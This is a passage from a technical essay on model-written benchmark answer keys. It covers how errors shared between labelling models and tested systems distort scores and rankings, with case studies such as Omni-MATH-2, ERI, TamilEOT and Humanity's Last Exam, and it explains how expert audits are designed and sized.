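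In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and on ten of them both accept the false claim. On six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, which contradicts the false one. The joint error rate is 10%, and the contradictions show without labels that it is at least 6%.

On the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The bound does not count these errors because the verdicts are consistent. Two models that both accept "61 is larger than 72" and reject "61 is smaller than 72" produce the same pattern of one acceptance and one rejection as two models that are right. The same verdicts would be correct if the true and false claims were swapped, so analyzing the verdicts cannot reveal the error without extra assumptions.

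How many joint errors the bound catches depends heavily on how the models tend to answer. The text outputs leaned towards "yes", which produces many contradictions, and the bound caught 71–98% of joint errors, depending on the dataset. After the researchers adjusted the threshold to remove that lean, it caught 30–78%. The bound catches almost no errors from a model that answers contradictory claims consistently, however often that model is wrong.

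This limits the bound's use for answer keys. A multiple-choice key has only one answer per item, so it cannot contradict itself within an item. A developer would have to ask the labelling model and the system to judge each claim in a pair separately. A high result would be clear evidence of shared errors, but a result near zero would not show that they are rare, particularly with strong models, which are likely to contradict themselves less. The bound is also guaranteed only if exactly one claim in each pair is true.

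### Estimates and forecasts

Models also share errors on questions without answer options, where there is no tempting wrong option that could attract many of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on 529 questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The models answered each question about 350 times, and the study measured their errors in powers of ten. For a typical model, about 91% of the variation in its errors came from its average error on each question, and the rest came from differences between repeated answers. This supports the earlier doubt about BenchMaker's use of repeated answers as a check.

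Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other near two million. After the researchers removed that common tendency, the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The models' wrong answers would rarely be identical, but a grader that accepts any answer within a factor of ten of the key would often treat them as matches.

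*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But that should affect people too, so it does not obviously explain the difference between models and people.

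### Why the mistakes coincide

The formula is the same whatever causes the overlap, but the cause determines what a developer can do about it. If models learned the same falsehoods from the same text, a labelling model with different training would avoid some of them, but if the questions themselves are misleading, it would probably make the same mistakes.

When a supposedly trusted label is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to have made the same mistake. This can badly distort the measurements for accurate models, which make few real mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels on a four-option test are wrong at random, and two models make independent mistakes. If each model is truly wrong on 40% of questions, their apparent matching rate is 37%, barely above chance. If each is truly wrong on only 10%, the apparent rate is 78%, and CAPA is 0.28 instead of 0.03.

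Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rises with accuracy. Land and Bikel report errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests behind that finding. Bad labels could therefore produce some of the reported rise.

Bad labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their key and flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly mislabeled. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors (0.28 for text outputs and 0.36 for probes) on a dataset of curated statements with almost no label noise. The correlations on their noisiest dataset were lower, at 0.24 and 0.19.

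Difficulty is another possible explanation, because items that are hard for every model raise the overlap even between models that have nothing else in common. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answer, since models that guessed at random would match only at the chance rate. Models must also be more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that wrong answers from two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if every wrong option were equally likely. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain their trend. Gorbett and colleagues think difficulty probably matters in their data, because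 changing the model family made so little difference.

Ambiguous questions also contribute to the errors models share. Manrique and colleagues examined why models failed on the ten questions that the fewest models got right. They judged one question ambiguous, one dependent on contested doctrine and one flawed, with an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Two others relied on a document the models did not have, and in two more a "both" or "none" option probably caused the failures. On the ambiguous and contested questions, the models' common answer may be as defensible as the key's.

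The evidence that common training text causes shared mistakes is mostly indirect. Models with the same base architecture match more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and Goel and colleagues found a stronger rise in similarity among models tuned to follow instructions. Both findings are consistent with similar training producing similar mistakes, but neither isolates the text as the cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič say their correlations cannot distinguish shared knowledge from properties of the questions. It would be premature to name a single cause. Tempting wrong answers are the explanation with the most direct support, but they may themselves come from misconceptions that are common in the training text.

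### The labelling model's advantage on its own test

Overlap is greatest when the labelling model is also one of the systems under test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting advantage in *SILENCER*, using their own BenchMaker system. Seven models each generated a benchmark, and every model took all seven. To compare benchmarks of different difficulty, the researchers divided a model's score by a reference group's average score. They then subtracted the same ratio calculated on a human-labelled benchmark and called the difference self-bias.

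When a model took its own test, its lead over the group grew on average by about 10% of the group's average score in mathematics (a self-bias of 0.103) and about 6% in language understanding (0.058).

The researchers measured three possible sources separately. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they kept the human-written questions and replaced the human labels with the model's. To measure the effect of language style, they kept the human labels and had the model rephrase the questions. To measure the effect of question domain, meaning a model's tendency to ask about what it is good at, they used the model's own questions with independent wording and labels.

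| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias, so they must overlap, and the percentages are shares of their sum. Wrong labels still clearly have the largest effect. A developer who uses human-written questions and model-written answers avoids the two smaller effects but still has the bias from wrong labels.

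The "independent" labels for the question-domain test came from another model, OpenAI's o3-mini. It judged the generated labels to be 87.7% accurate on average, but any mistakes it shared with the generators would make that figure too high.

Self-bias can also arise without a list of wrong answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation tests for which a model wrote the source texts and graded the translations. Both roles biased the results towards the model's own translations, and together they were enough for each model to rank itself first. More varied source texts only partly reduced the bias.

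### Choosing a labelling model from another company

The obvious precaution is to take the key from a company whose models are not being tested. This prevents the extreme case, in which a model marks its own answers, and there is some evidence that it also helps in less extreme cases. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' matching rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 7.6. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tend to give higher scores to models from their own families.

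But the advantage is small and doesn't always appear. In *Play Favorites*, Llama and Mistral graders did not favour models from their own families. In the Colombian study, GPT-5.4 graded its own free-text answers more harshly, relative to human scores, than it graded other models' answers. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points to the matching rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy added 13.5. Two HELM models with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

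Manrique and colleagues report that their models cluster by capability rather than provider, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. This is weaker evidence about which models share mistakes than it looks, because they clustered on raw agreement, and accurate models agree largely because they give the same correct answers.

Gorbett and colleagues tested most directly whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models shared a family.

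Using a key written by a model from a different family than the tested model could help more when the key is good, because a smaller share of their joint errors would be coincidental. If both models had error rates of 5%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint errors by about a quarter and reduce the overlap from 0.39 to 0.30. This assumes that the correlations hold at much lower error rates than those in the study.

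Even so, less overlap can move the measured error rate further from the true one. On yes/no items, a system with a true error rate of 5% would have a measured error rate of 6.1% at the higher correlation, 7.0% at the lower one, and 9.5% with an independent key. Independence does improve the ranking, as with random errors in the key, and a developer who knows the key's error rate can then correct the score.

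A model from another family can also check an existing key. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes Laya, a system trained and tested on labels from the same generator. A model from a different family agreed with the test key on 96.5% of 1,065 items. Laya made 140 errors on average, 15 of them on the 37 disputed items, so the paper attributes 11% of its errors to label disagreement. That calculation leaves out mistakes that Laya shares with the key, which are scored as correct, and wrong labels that both labelling models agree on.

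Measured similarity is a better guide than the company name for a developer choosing between labelling models. Tieman and Markou measure similarity without labels. They collect two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts and test how much better the texts compress together than apart, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose texts shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22, and it roughly halved when the researchers used stronger models to measure meaning. The measure could help a developer choose a model, but it cannot supply the values of t and m needed to correct a score.

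## Telling whether the systems have overtaken the answer key

A developer without trusted labels cannot calculate the error overlap or the matching rate, but can look for signs that the systems have overtaken the key. Published scores alone can show whether the leading systems cluster around the same score, whether newer systems score below older ones, and whether models related to the labelling model lead. Checking whether strong systems fail the same items requires each system's individual answers, and checking whether the ranking depends on the key or the grader requires a second key or grader. Each sign can also have other causes.

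### Scores that bunch at a common level

Systems much better than the labelling model all score near the label-noise ceiling, as C does in the running example, so their leaderboard scores are similar even if they still differ in accuracy.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked whether the top scores were bunched together on 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated exp(−R²). The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. They call a result of at least 0.7 high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

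Scores count as bunched rather easily under this index, because its standard error uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. A 2,000-item benchmark is treated as if it had about 45 items. If B led the running example with 95.7% and a system with A's 92.6% came fifth, the index would be 0.68, just short of "high", even though the 62-item gap between them is more than four ordinary standard errors. With the full item count, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. A developer checking one benchmark should use the full count.

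Scores may also bunch because the remaining items are too hard for every current system or because the benchmark is too small to tell the systems apart, so bunching alone doesn't identify the cause. Akhtar and colleagues found that the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20. But those 40 were also about 20 months older on average, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Because the true ceiling is usually unknown, they use the best observed score instead. That works for measuring bunching, but a developer who suspects errors in the key needs an independent estimate of its accuracy to compare with the level at which scores have stalled.

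Rising scores don't guarantee that a benchmark still measures ability either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped reporting results on that popular coding benchmark. Some of its tests demanded details that the task description left out, and models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass, so higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. If all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge of the tests could score only about 70%.

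### Newer systems that score below older ones

A drop in score from one model generation to the next, as when C replaces B in the running example, is a more specific sign than bunching that systems have overtaken the key, because developers rarely release a model that is worse at most things. But a drop can also come from chance, more frequent refusals, a change in answer format, or a real loss of ability in one area.

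Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found a similar anomaly when they tested three models on six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score on four of them but came last on PHYBench, with 26.5% against 39.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists then reviewed 56 PHYBench questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. They blamed the grader for 40 of these, the question or reference answer for 13, and the model for three. The grader, a program that compared formulas by their form, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6·P/18.

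With the flawed questions removed and a language model as the grader, GPT-5.6-Sol came first with 90.2%, ahead of Gemini at 89.9% and Fable at 87.6%. Its earlier last place was clearly wrong, but its new first place is doubtful. It leads by 0.3 points on 87 questions, and the physicists looked for faults only among questions it had failed, which favours it.

So a fall in the ranking can expose a serious fault in the scoring even when no labelling model was involved. To find the cause, a developer can ask an expert which answer is right on the items that the older system passed and the newer one failed. If the newer system is usually right, the problem is the key or the grader.

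### Relatives of the labelling model in the lead

A model that resembles the key's author can score higher because it makes the same errors, as the self-bias experiments showed. But first place alone means little, because that model may be the best system. A larger lead than it has on comparable tests with unrelated keys is better evidence that it gained from shared errors. Xu and colleagues compared each model's ranking of itself in translation with the order the other models agreed on, and they found the same self-bias on open-ended chat questions.

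A model related to the key's author may still be gaining from errors it shares with the key, even if it ranks in the middle of the table. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, some models did consistently worse on model-written benchmarks than their results on the human-labelled one would predict. A disadvantage of that kind could hide the gain.

This sign is also evidence that a system resembles the labelling model, not that the system has overtaken that model. System A shares more errors with the key than B or C does, yet it is much less accurate than the labelling model.

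### Strong systems that fail the same items

When the key is wrong, good systems tend to be marked wrong together, but they also fail together on hard items. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images and found 695 on which every model was marked wrong. Human reviewers confirmed a defect in only 27.8% of those.

The physics audit gave a very different result. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts, and found the model at fault in only 12 (5%). On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by domain experts, the model was at fault in eight of 98 cases.

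Much of the difference probably comes from how good the systems were. The best model on MMGist's final set scored 66.8%, so there was still plenty that models could not do, whereas the physics model solved most of the sound questions. As a system improves, it makes fewer mistakes of its own, so errors in the key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. In the running example, 14% of the answers marked wrong are in fact correct for system A, 47% for B and 78% for C.

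These disagreements also provide the most direct test of whether a system has overtaken the key. When the system and the key give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. An expert can review a random sample of them and count how often each side is right. In the running example, the key is right more often than A (120 items to 20), as often as B (40 each) and less often than C (20 to 80), so only C has overtaken it. The gap between the two counts equals the difference in true errors. For C, that gap is 60 items, because the key has 100 errors and C has 40. Reviewing only the disagreements shows which of the two is more accurate, but it gives a biased estimate of the error rate.

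Without an expert, the pattern of marks across systems can narrow the search for errors in the key. In the running example, the share of answers that match the key rises with true accuracy on items where the key is right, from 93.7% for A to 97.9% for B and 98.9% for C, but falls from 72% to 54% to 18% on items where the key is wrong. An item that stronger systems fail more often than weaker ones is therefore suspect. Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels, formalises this by estimating how the chance of a correct mark on each item changes with a system's ability. The ability estimate should ideally come from other tests, since an overtaken key would rank B above C.

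Even a well-chosen flagged item may not be evidence against the labelling model. When Land and Bikel inspected their flagged items by hand, the most common fault was in how the developers had built the benchmark. One template, for example, paired a response that had to be very short with a detailed response into which the developers had inserted an error. The key marked the short one as better, but its brevity could be a worse flaw than the error.

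Automatic flags also miss many faults. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested signals based on the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. On 373 questions with expert labels, the signals caught between two and four of the nine known flaws. Nine flaws are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the paper sensibly recommends using the signals to decide which questions a person should read first, not to find every flaw.

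The faults that most inflate weak systems' scores are on items that every system passes, because a mistake shared by the key and all the systems looks like an easy question. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, is unusual in having sent experts both the 20 questions that the fewest of its 21 models answered correctly and 20 that all of them did. It included the easy ones because they do little to separate models, but the same review could also catch mistakes that every model shares with the key.

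### Changing the grader: Omni-MATH-2

If replacing only the grader changes the ranking, at least one of the two graders is unreliable. The most detailed example is Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems taken mostly from contest pages and a mathematics forum. Its original grader, Omni-Judge, is a small model trained to decide whether an answer matches the reference. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the problems and then compared Omni-Judge with a newer grader, GPT-5 mini.

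A mathematician with PhD-level training went through every problem statement twice, checking that it was readable, that it gave enough information to solve the problem, and that a grader could check the answer against a reference. The revision changed 647 problems (14.6%) but did not cover the reference answers. Another check tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for this kind of grading: 115 asked for a proof, 61 depended on an image, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were duplicates, empty or otherwise unusable, with some overlap between groups. Removing these left 4,181 problems, called Omni-MATH-2-Filtered.

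Five models answered the filtered problems, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini both graded the same set of answers. The last two columns show the score from Omni-Judge minus the score from GPT-5 mini, in percentage points, on the easiest and hardest quarters of the problems.

| | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Gap, easiest quarter | Gap, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
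| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Kimi led under Omni-Judge, but Gemini led under GPT-5 mini, scoring 6.5 points higher than it had under Omni-Judge. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, the gap between the graders widened steadily as the problems got harder. For Kimi and GPT-5, the gap reversed, and Omni-Judge gave higher scores than GPT-5 mini on the hardest problems. An error that affected all answers equally could not produce this pattern.

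Two graders can also give similar totals while disagreeing on many individual answers. GPT-5's two scores differ by only about 44 answers, yet the graders disagreed on 338, so GPT-5 mini alone accepted about 191 of those and Omni-Judge alone accepted about 147.

To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 cases. Fourteen had dataset errors, 11 with a wrong or incomplete reference answer and three with an ambiguous question. In 84 of the rest, the mathematicians could tell which grader was wrong, and it was Omni-Judge in 81 (96.4%). Its usual mistake was misjudging whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

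A better grader cannot fix errors in the dataset's reference answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but GPT-5 found an infinite family that includes (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini had been instructed to trust the reference, so it marked the correct answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it correct only because it overlooked the difference between the answer and the reference. If the sample is representative, about 37 of the 338 disagreements involve a bad reference answer, which is 0.9% of all the problems. The true share is probably higher, since this count leaves out every problem on which the graders agreed.

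The evidence that Omni-Judge is the worse grader is very strong for GPT-5's answers. It is less direct for the change in first place, which depends mostly on Gemini's answers, because the mathematicians did not review those. The reviewers also consulted a group of models that included GPT-5 on some hard cases. Bias in GPT-5 mini towards its own model family probably does not explain the new ranking, since GPT-5 gained only one point from the change of grader.

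Swapping graders also doesn't reveal faults that both graders share. On 28 of the problems with a missing image, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both graders also rejected many good estimates that would have earned nearly full marks under the contest's own rules.

### Changing the key: database queries and TPS-CalcBench

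Replacing the key is more work than replacing the grader, but it tests the reference answers. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) did this for BIRD, a benchmark on which systems turn questions into database queries, by correcting a subset of the items and re-running 16 systems. Twelve scored higher, and the ranking changed considerably. For the average system, 16.4 answers changed from wrong to correct and 8.0 from correct to wrong, so the old key's errors had lowered scores about twice as often as they had raised them. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of BIRD's 1,534 development items are flawed and advises caution about small differences at the top of the leaderboard.

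*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) is a set of engineering calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, with problems extracted from a graduate textbook. The final set has 420 items, and Zheng, Qiao and Huang kept an 810-item version from before the final checks and repairs as a noisy comparison. A language model graded each solution on eight aspects, such as the choice of formula and the consistency of units, for a total out of 100.

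| | Uncleaned (810 items) | Cleaned (420 items) | Change | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2 | 87.9 | +3.7 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 78.4 | 80.0 | +1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 82.2 | +6.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.6 | 77.8 | +3.2 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.1 | 75.3 | +5.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.8 | 42.2 | +4.4 | 10 | 10 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that noise in a benchmark changes both scores and ranks. Scores rose after cleaning, which fits that explanation, but the removed problems could also have been harder. The change in ranks is fairly weak evidence. GLM-5 led GPT-5.1 by 2.8 points before cleaning and trailed by 2.2 afterwards, and both gaps are smaller than the three to five points of uncertainty that the researchers attribute to their grader. The grader also returned a usable score for only about 340 of GPT-5.1's answers on the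 cleaned set, compared with all 420 of GLM-5's. Re-scoring both models on the problems that appear in both versions would be a fairer test.

Neither benchmark shows systems overtaking a labelling model. BIRD's faults are annotation errors. The noise in *TPS-CalcBench* mostly lowered the marks for reading the given values and handling units, which suggests that the questions were garbled or incomplete. A changed ranking shows that the choice of key matters, but a developer has to read the affected items to learn why.

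### The published defence of one model-written key

The ERI engineering benchmark is a good test of these checks because Naser and colleagues openly argue that its key is sound. GPT-5 Mini wrote all 57,750 questions and answers, and seven models answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions. Three other models compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (4.31) and DeepSeek V3.1 (4.30). Mistral 7B was next at 3.81, and the lowest average was 2.96.

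GPT-5 scored highest, and GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper version of it, wrote the answer key. Such a close relation between the leader and the key's author is a warning sign, though GPT-5 may well have been the best of the seven systems anyway. The relation also means that at least one tested system had probably overtaken the key's author from the start. Naser and colleagues offer four arguments against circularity.

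Systematic errors in the key can distort the ranking if they affect some models more than others. The paper says they do not distort it, because the benchmark measures relative performance, but this requires every model to gain or lose the same amount from the wrong references. That would be roughly true of random slips, but not if GPT-5 repeats more of GPT-5 Mini's mistakes than Claude does, or if strong models correct mistakes that weak ones repeat. In the extreme case, the key can reverse the ranking.

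A wrong reference can separate two models by at most four points on one item, so if 4% of the references are wrong, they can add at most 0.16 to the gap between two models' average scores. GPT-5's lead of 0.17 would therefore remain if the key is at least 96% accurate. The larger gap of 0.49 between DeepSeek and Mistral 7B would remain even if 12% of the references were wrong. The broad tiers are therefore quite believable if the key contains few enough errors, even if those errors affect some models more than others.

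An argument about relative performance cannot support absolute claims either. The paper also concludes that the leading models show "near-expert performance" and that the smallest ones are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Both conclusions depend on the references being right.

**The models share no training pipeline.** The paper points out that the model that wrote the key, the tested models and the graders come from several companies. This rules out the worst arrangement, in which one model writes the questions, answers them and grades itself. The graders' scores also agreed reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.80, and every grader ranked the tested models in the same order.

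But OpenAI made the labelling model, the top-scoring model and one of the three graders (GPT-4.1 Mini), so the premise is doubtful for the comparison where it matters most. Models related to the other two graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3, were also tested. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so errors would not be independent even if the labelling model, graders and tested models all came from different companies. Using three graders doesn't help with a bad reference, because all three compared answers with the same one.

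Three leading models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, all agreed with the key on 68.8% of the items, scoring at least 4.0. Naser and colleagues infer that the reference answers for these items are sound, since otherwise at least one of the models would have given a different answer. This inference is reasonable for most of the items, but it fails where all three models share the key's errors.

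In the running example, System B repeats 54 of the key's 100 errors. If three systems like B repeated errors independently, all three would match the key on about 16 of its wrong entries. If they all repeated the same errors, they would match it on 54. Even in the second case, fewer than 3% of the unanimous answers would be wrong. Convergence is thus good evidence that a typical reference is right, but it would leave about 16 to 54 of the key's errors undetected. It also provides no support for the other 31.2% of ERI's items, where most of the detectable errors should be.

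**Small models rarely beat large ones.** If the key's answer is made up, a strong model should answer correctly and lose marks, while a small model might repeat the invention and score well. The leading models scored 3.0 or less on 1.7% of items, and small models outscored them on fewer than 0.1%. The paper calls this an upper bound on systematic hallucination in the key.

This count isn't an upper bound on the key's errors, because when the leading models share an error with the key, they score well on that item and it isn't counted. The method also fails in the running example if B and C are the leading models. B disagrees with the key on 46 of its 100 wrong entries, so both systems can be marked wrong on at most 46 of them. Both can be wrong on at most 20 of the items where the key is right. The method would flag no more than 66 of the 2,000 items and put the "upper bound" at 3.3% or lower,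 although the key is wrong on 5%.

The rarity of small models beating large ones is even weaker evidence. A small model's win would reveal a wrong reference only if the small model had made the same mistake as the reference. Many ERI answers are calculations or long explanations, and a small model that gets one wrong will seldom make the same error as the labelling model. Its answer then scores badly whether the reference is right or wrong. The low figures do show that the leading models, as a group, seldom disagree strongly with the key, so the key is very unlikely to be full of obvious nonsense.

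Naser and colleagues do not treat these arguments as conclusive. They plan to have experts check a sample from every part of the benchmark against established engineering codes and standards, and to include a human-verified subset in the next version. Checking the sample would give a direct estimate of the key's error rate. If the experts also graded the answers that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek gave to the items where the key is wrong, the results would show whether GPT-5 gains more than the others from the key's mistakes.

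## Auditing the answer key with experts

In an expert audit like the one Naser and colleagues plan for ERI, qualified people answer a random sample of the items. Comparing their answers with the key shows how many entries are wrong.

### How to run the audit

The developer draws the sample at random from the whole benchmark. Checking only items that strong systems fail is a better way to find errors, but the error rate among those items is not the error rate of the whole key. If items come in groups, such as several questions about one conversation, the sample should include many groups, because errors within a group often have the same cause.

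Two experts then answer each item independently, without seeing the key or any system's answer. An expert who sees the key's answer can judge it without working out their own, and may accept a plausible mistake. If experts accepted half of the key's mistakes, a 5% error rate would appear to be 2.5%.

If the two experts disagree, or if they agree on an answer that differs from the key, a third expert adjudicates. The adjudicator sees the competing answers in random order, without knowing which one came from the key. The disputed items should be mixed with some on which both experts agreed with the key. Otherwise, reviewing the experts' disagreements with the key can lower the error count but never raise it.

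Experts also need to be able to mark an item as having no determinate answer, for example because the question leaves out an assumption. If they have to choose an answer, a faulty question will look like either a sound item or an error in the key. The developer should count the marked items separately and remove them from the benchmark, since no system can be right or wrong on them.

The experts make mistakes too. The formula for measured error still applies, with the labelling model as the system under test and the experts' answers as the key. If the experts were wrong on a random 3% of items, an audit of the running example's key would find an error rate of 7.7% instead of 5%. Using two experts helps. If each is wrong on 3% of items and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about one item in 1,100, and the adjudicator can resolve most of the items where only one is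 wrong.

### How many items to check

Suppose the experts find 10 wrong entries in a sample of 200. The key's estimated error rate is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9.0%. If they find 20 wrong entries in 400, the interval narrows to about 3.1% to 7.6%, and if they find 50 in 1,000, it narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many items.

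An answer key can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). Finding none in 300 therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of items checked, so a sample of 50 with no errors only rules out error rates above about 6%.

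A sample of 200 answers is enough to show that a key is bad, or to give a rough estimate of the ceiling that label errors put on scores, to compare with the top leaderboard scores. It is too small to certify a key for comparing systems whose scores differ by a point.

### Why the error rate cannot be subtracted

Subtracting the key's error rate from a system's measured error rate gives the system's true error rate only if the system correctly answers every item whose key entry is wrong. Subtraction assumes that each wrong entry added one error to the system's count. In the running example, it would give B an impossible error rate of −0.7% (4.3% minus 5%), C a rate of 0.1% instead of its true 2%, and A a rate of 2.4% instead of 10%.

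The developer has to correct the key and rescore the systems. Correcting only the 200 audited items would leave about 90 of the key's 100 errors in place. Scoring the systems on only those 200 items would remove the bias, but the sample is small. B would make about ten errors and C about four, and the 95% intervals for their error rates (2.4–9.0% and 0.5–5.0%) overlap heavily. Statistical methods that combine the audited items with the rest can do better than either approach.

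### TamilEOT: an audit that replaced the key

A small audit revealed a flaw in the original labels of *TamilEOT*, a dataset of pauses in Tamil phone calls. Those labels came from a rule that counted a pause as the end of a turn if the other person spoke next, and as unfinished if it fell inside a single segment of the transcript. One listener heard 197 clips once each, without seeing labels or transcripts, and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The rule had picked up where the transcriber chose to break the text instead of whether the speaker's sentence was complete.

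The project then tested seven audio models on the same clips. It chose Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with the listener on 97.5% of them, to relabel the original pool for $5.69. Two other models did about equally well, so the project picked among the three by price.

The dataset's estimated label-noise ceiling of 97.1% is based on very few errors. The published percentages are consistent with one wrong label among the 135 clips where the two sources of label evidence agreed, and four among the 62 where they disagreed. The 95% margin on the ceiling is about ±2.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from the disputed clips, which make up 37.7% of the test set. Drawing about 125 of the 197 clips from the disputed group would have reduced the margin to about ±2.0 points with no extra listening. An audit can sample more heavily where the key is doubtful, as long as the final estimate weights each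 group by its share of the benchmark.

If the project had not corrected three of the listener's labels, Gemini's agreement would have been 95.9%. The corrections were reasonable, but a second listen prompted by the models' disagreement can only raise the models' measured accuracy. The listener was wrong at least three times in 197, compared with five times for the labelling model, so the human labels were not much more accurate than the key they were used to check.

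### Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote most of the answer keys that the best-known audits checked. These audits therefore provide little evidence of how often a labelling model is wrong, but they show how many faults expert-written benchmarks contain and how much correcting those faults changes the scores.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this test, and human reviewers then narrowed them down.

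This filter concentrates errors, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong reference answer appears to fail, and the question gets through almost automatically. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those got through, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 that got through. Human review was supposed to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

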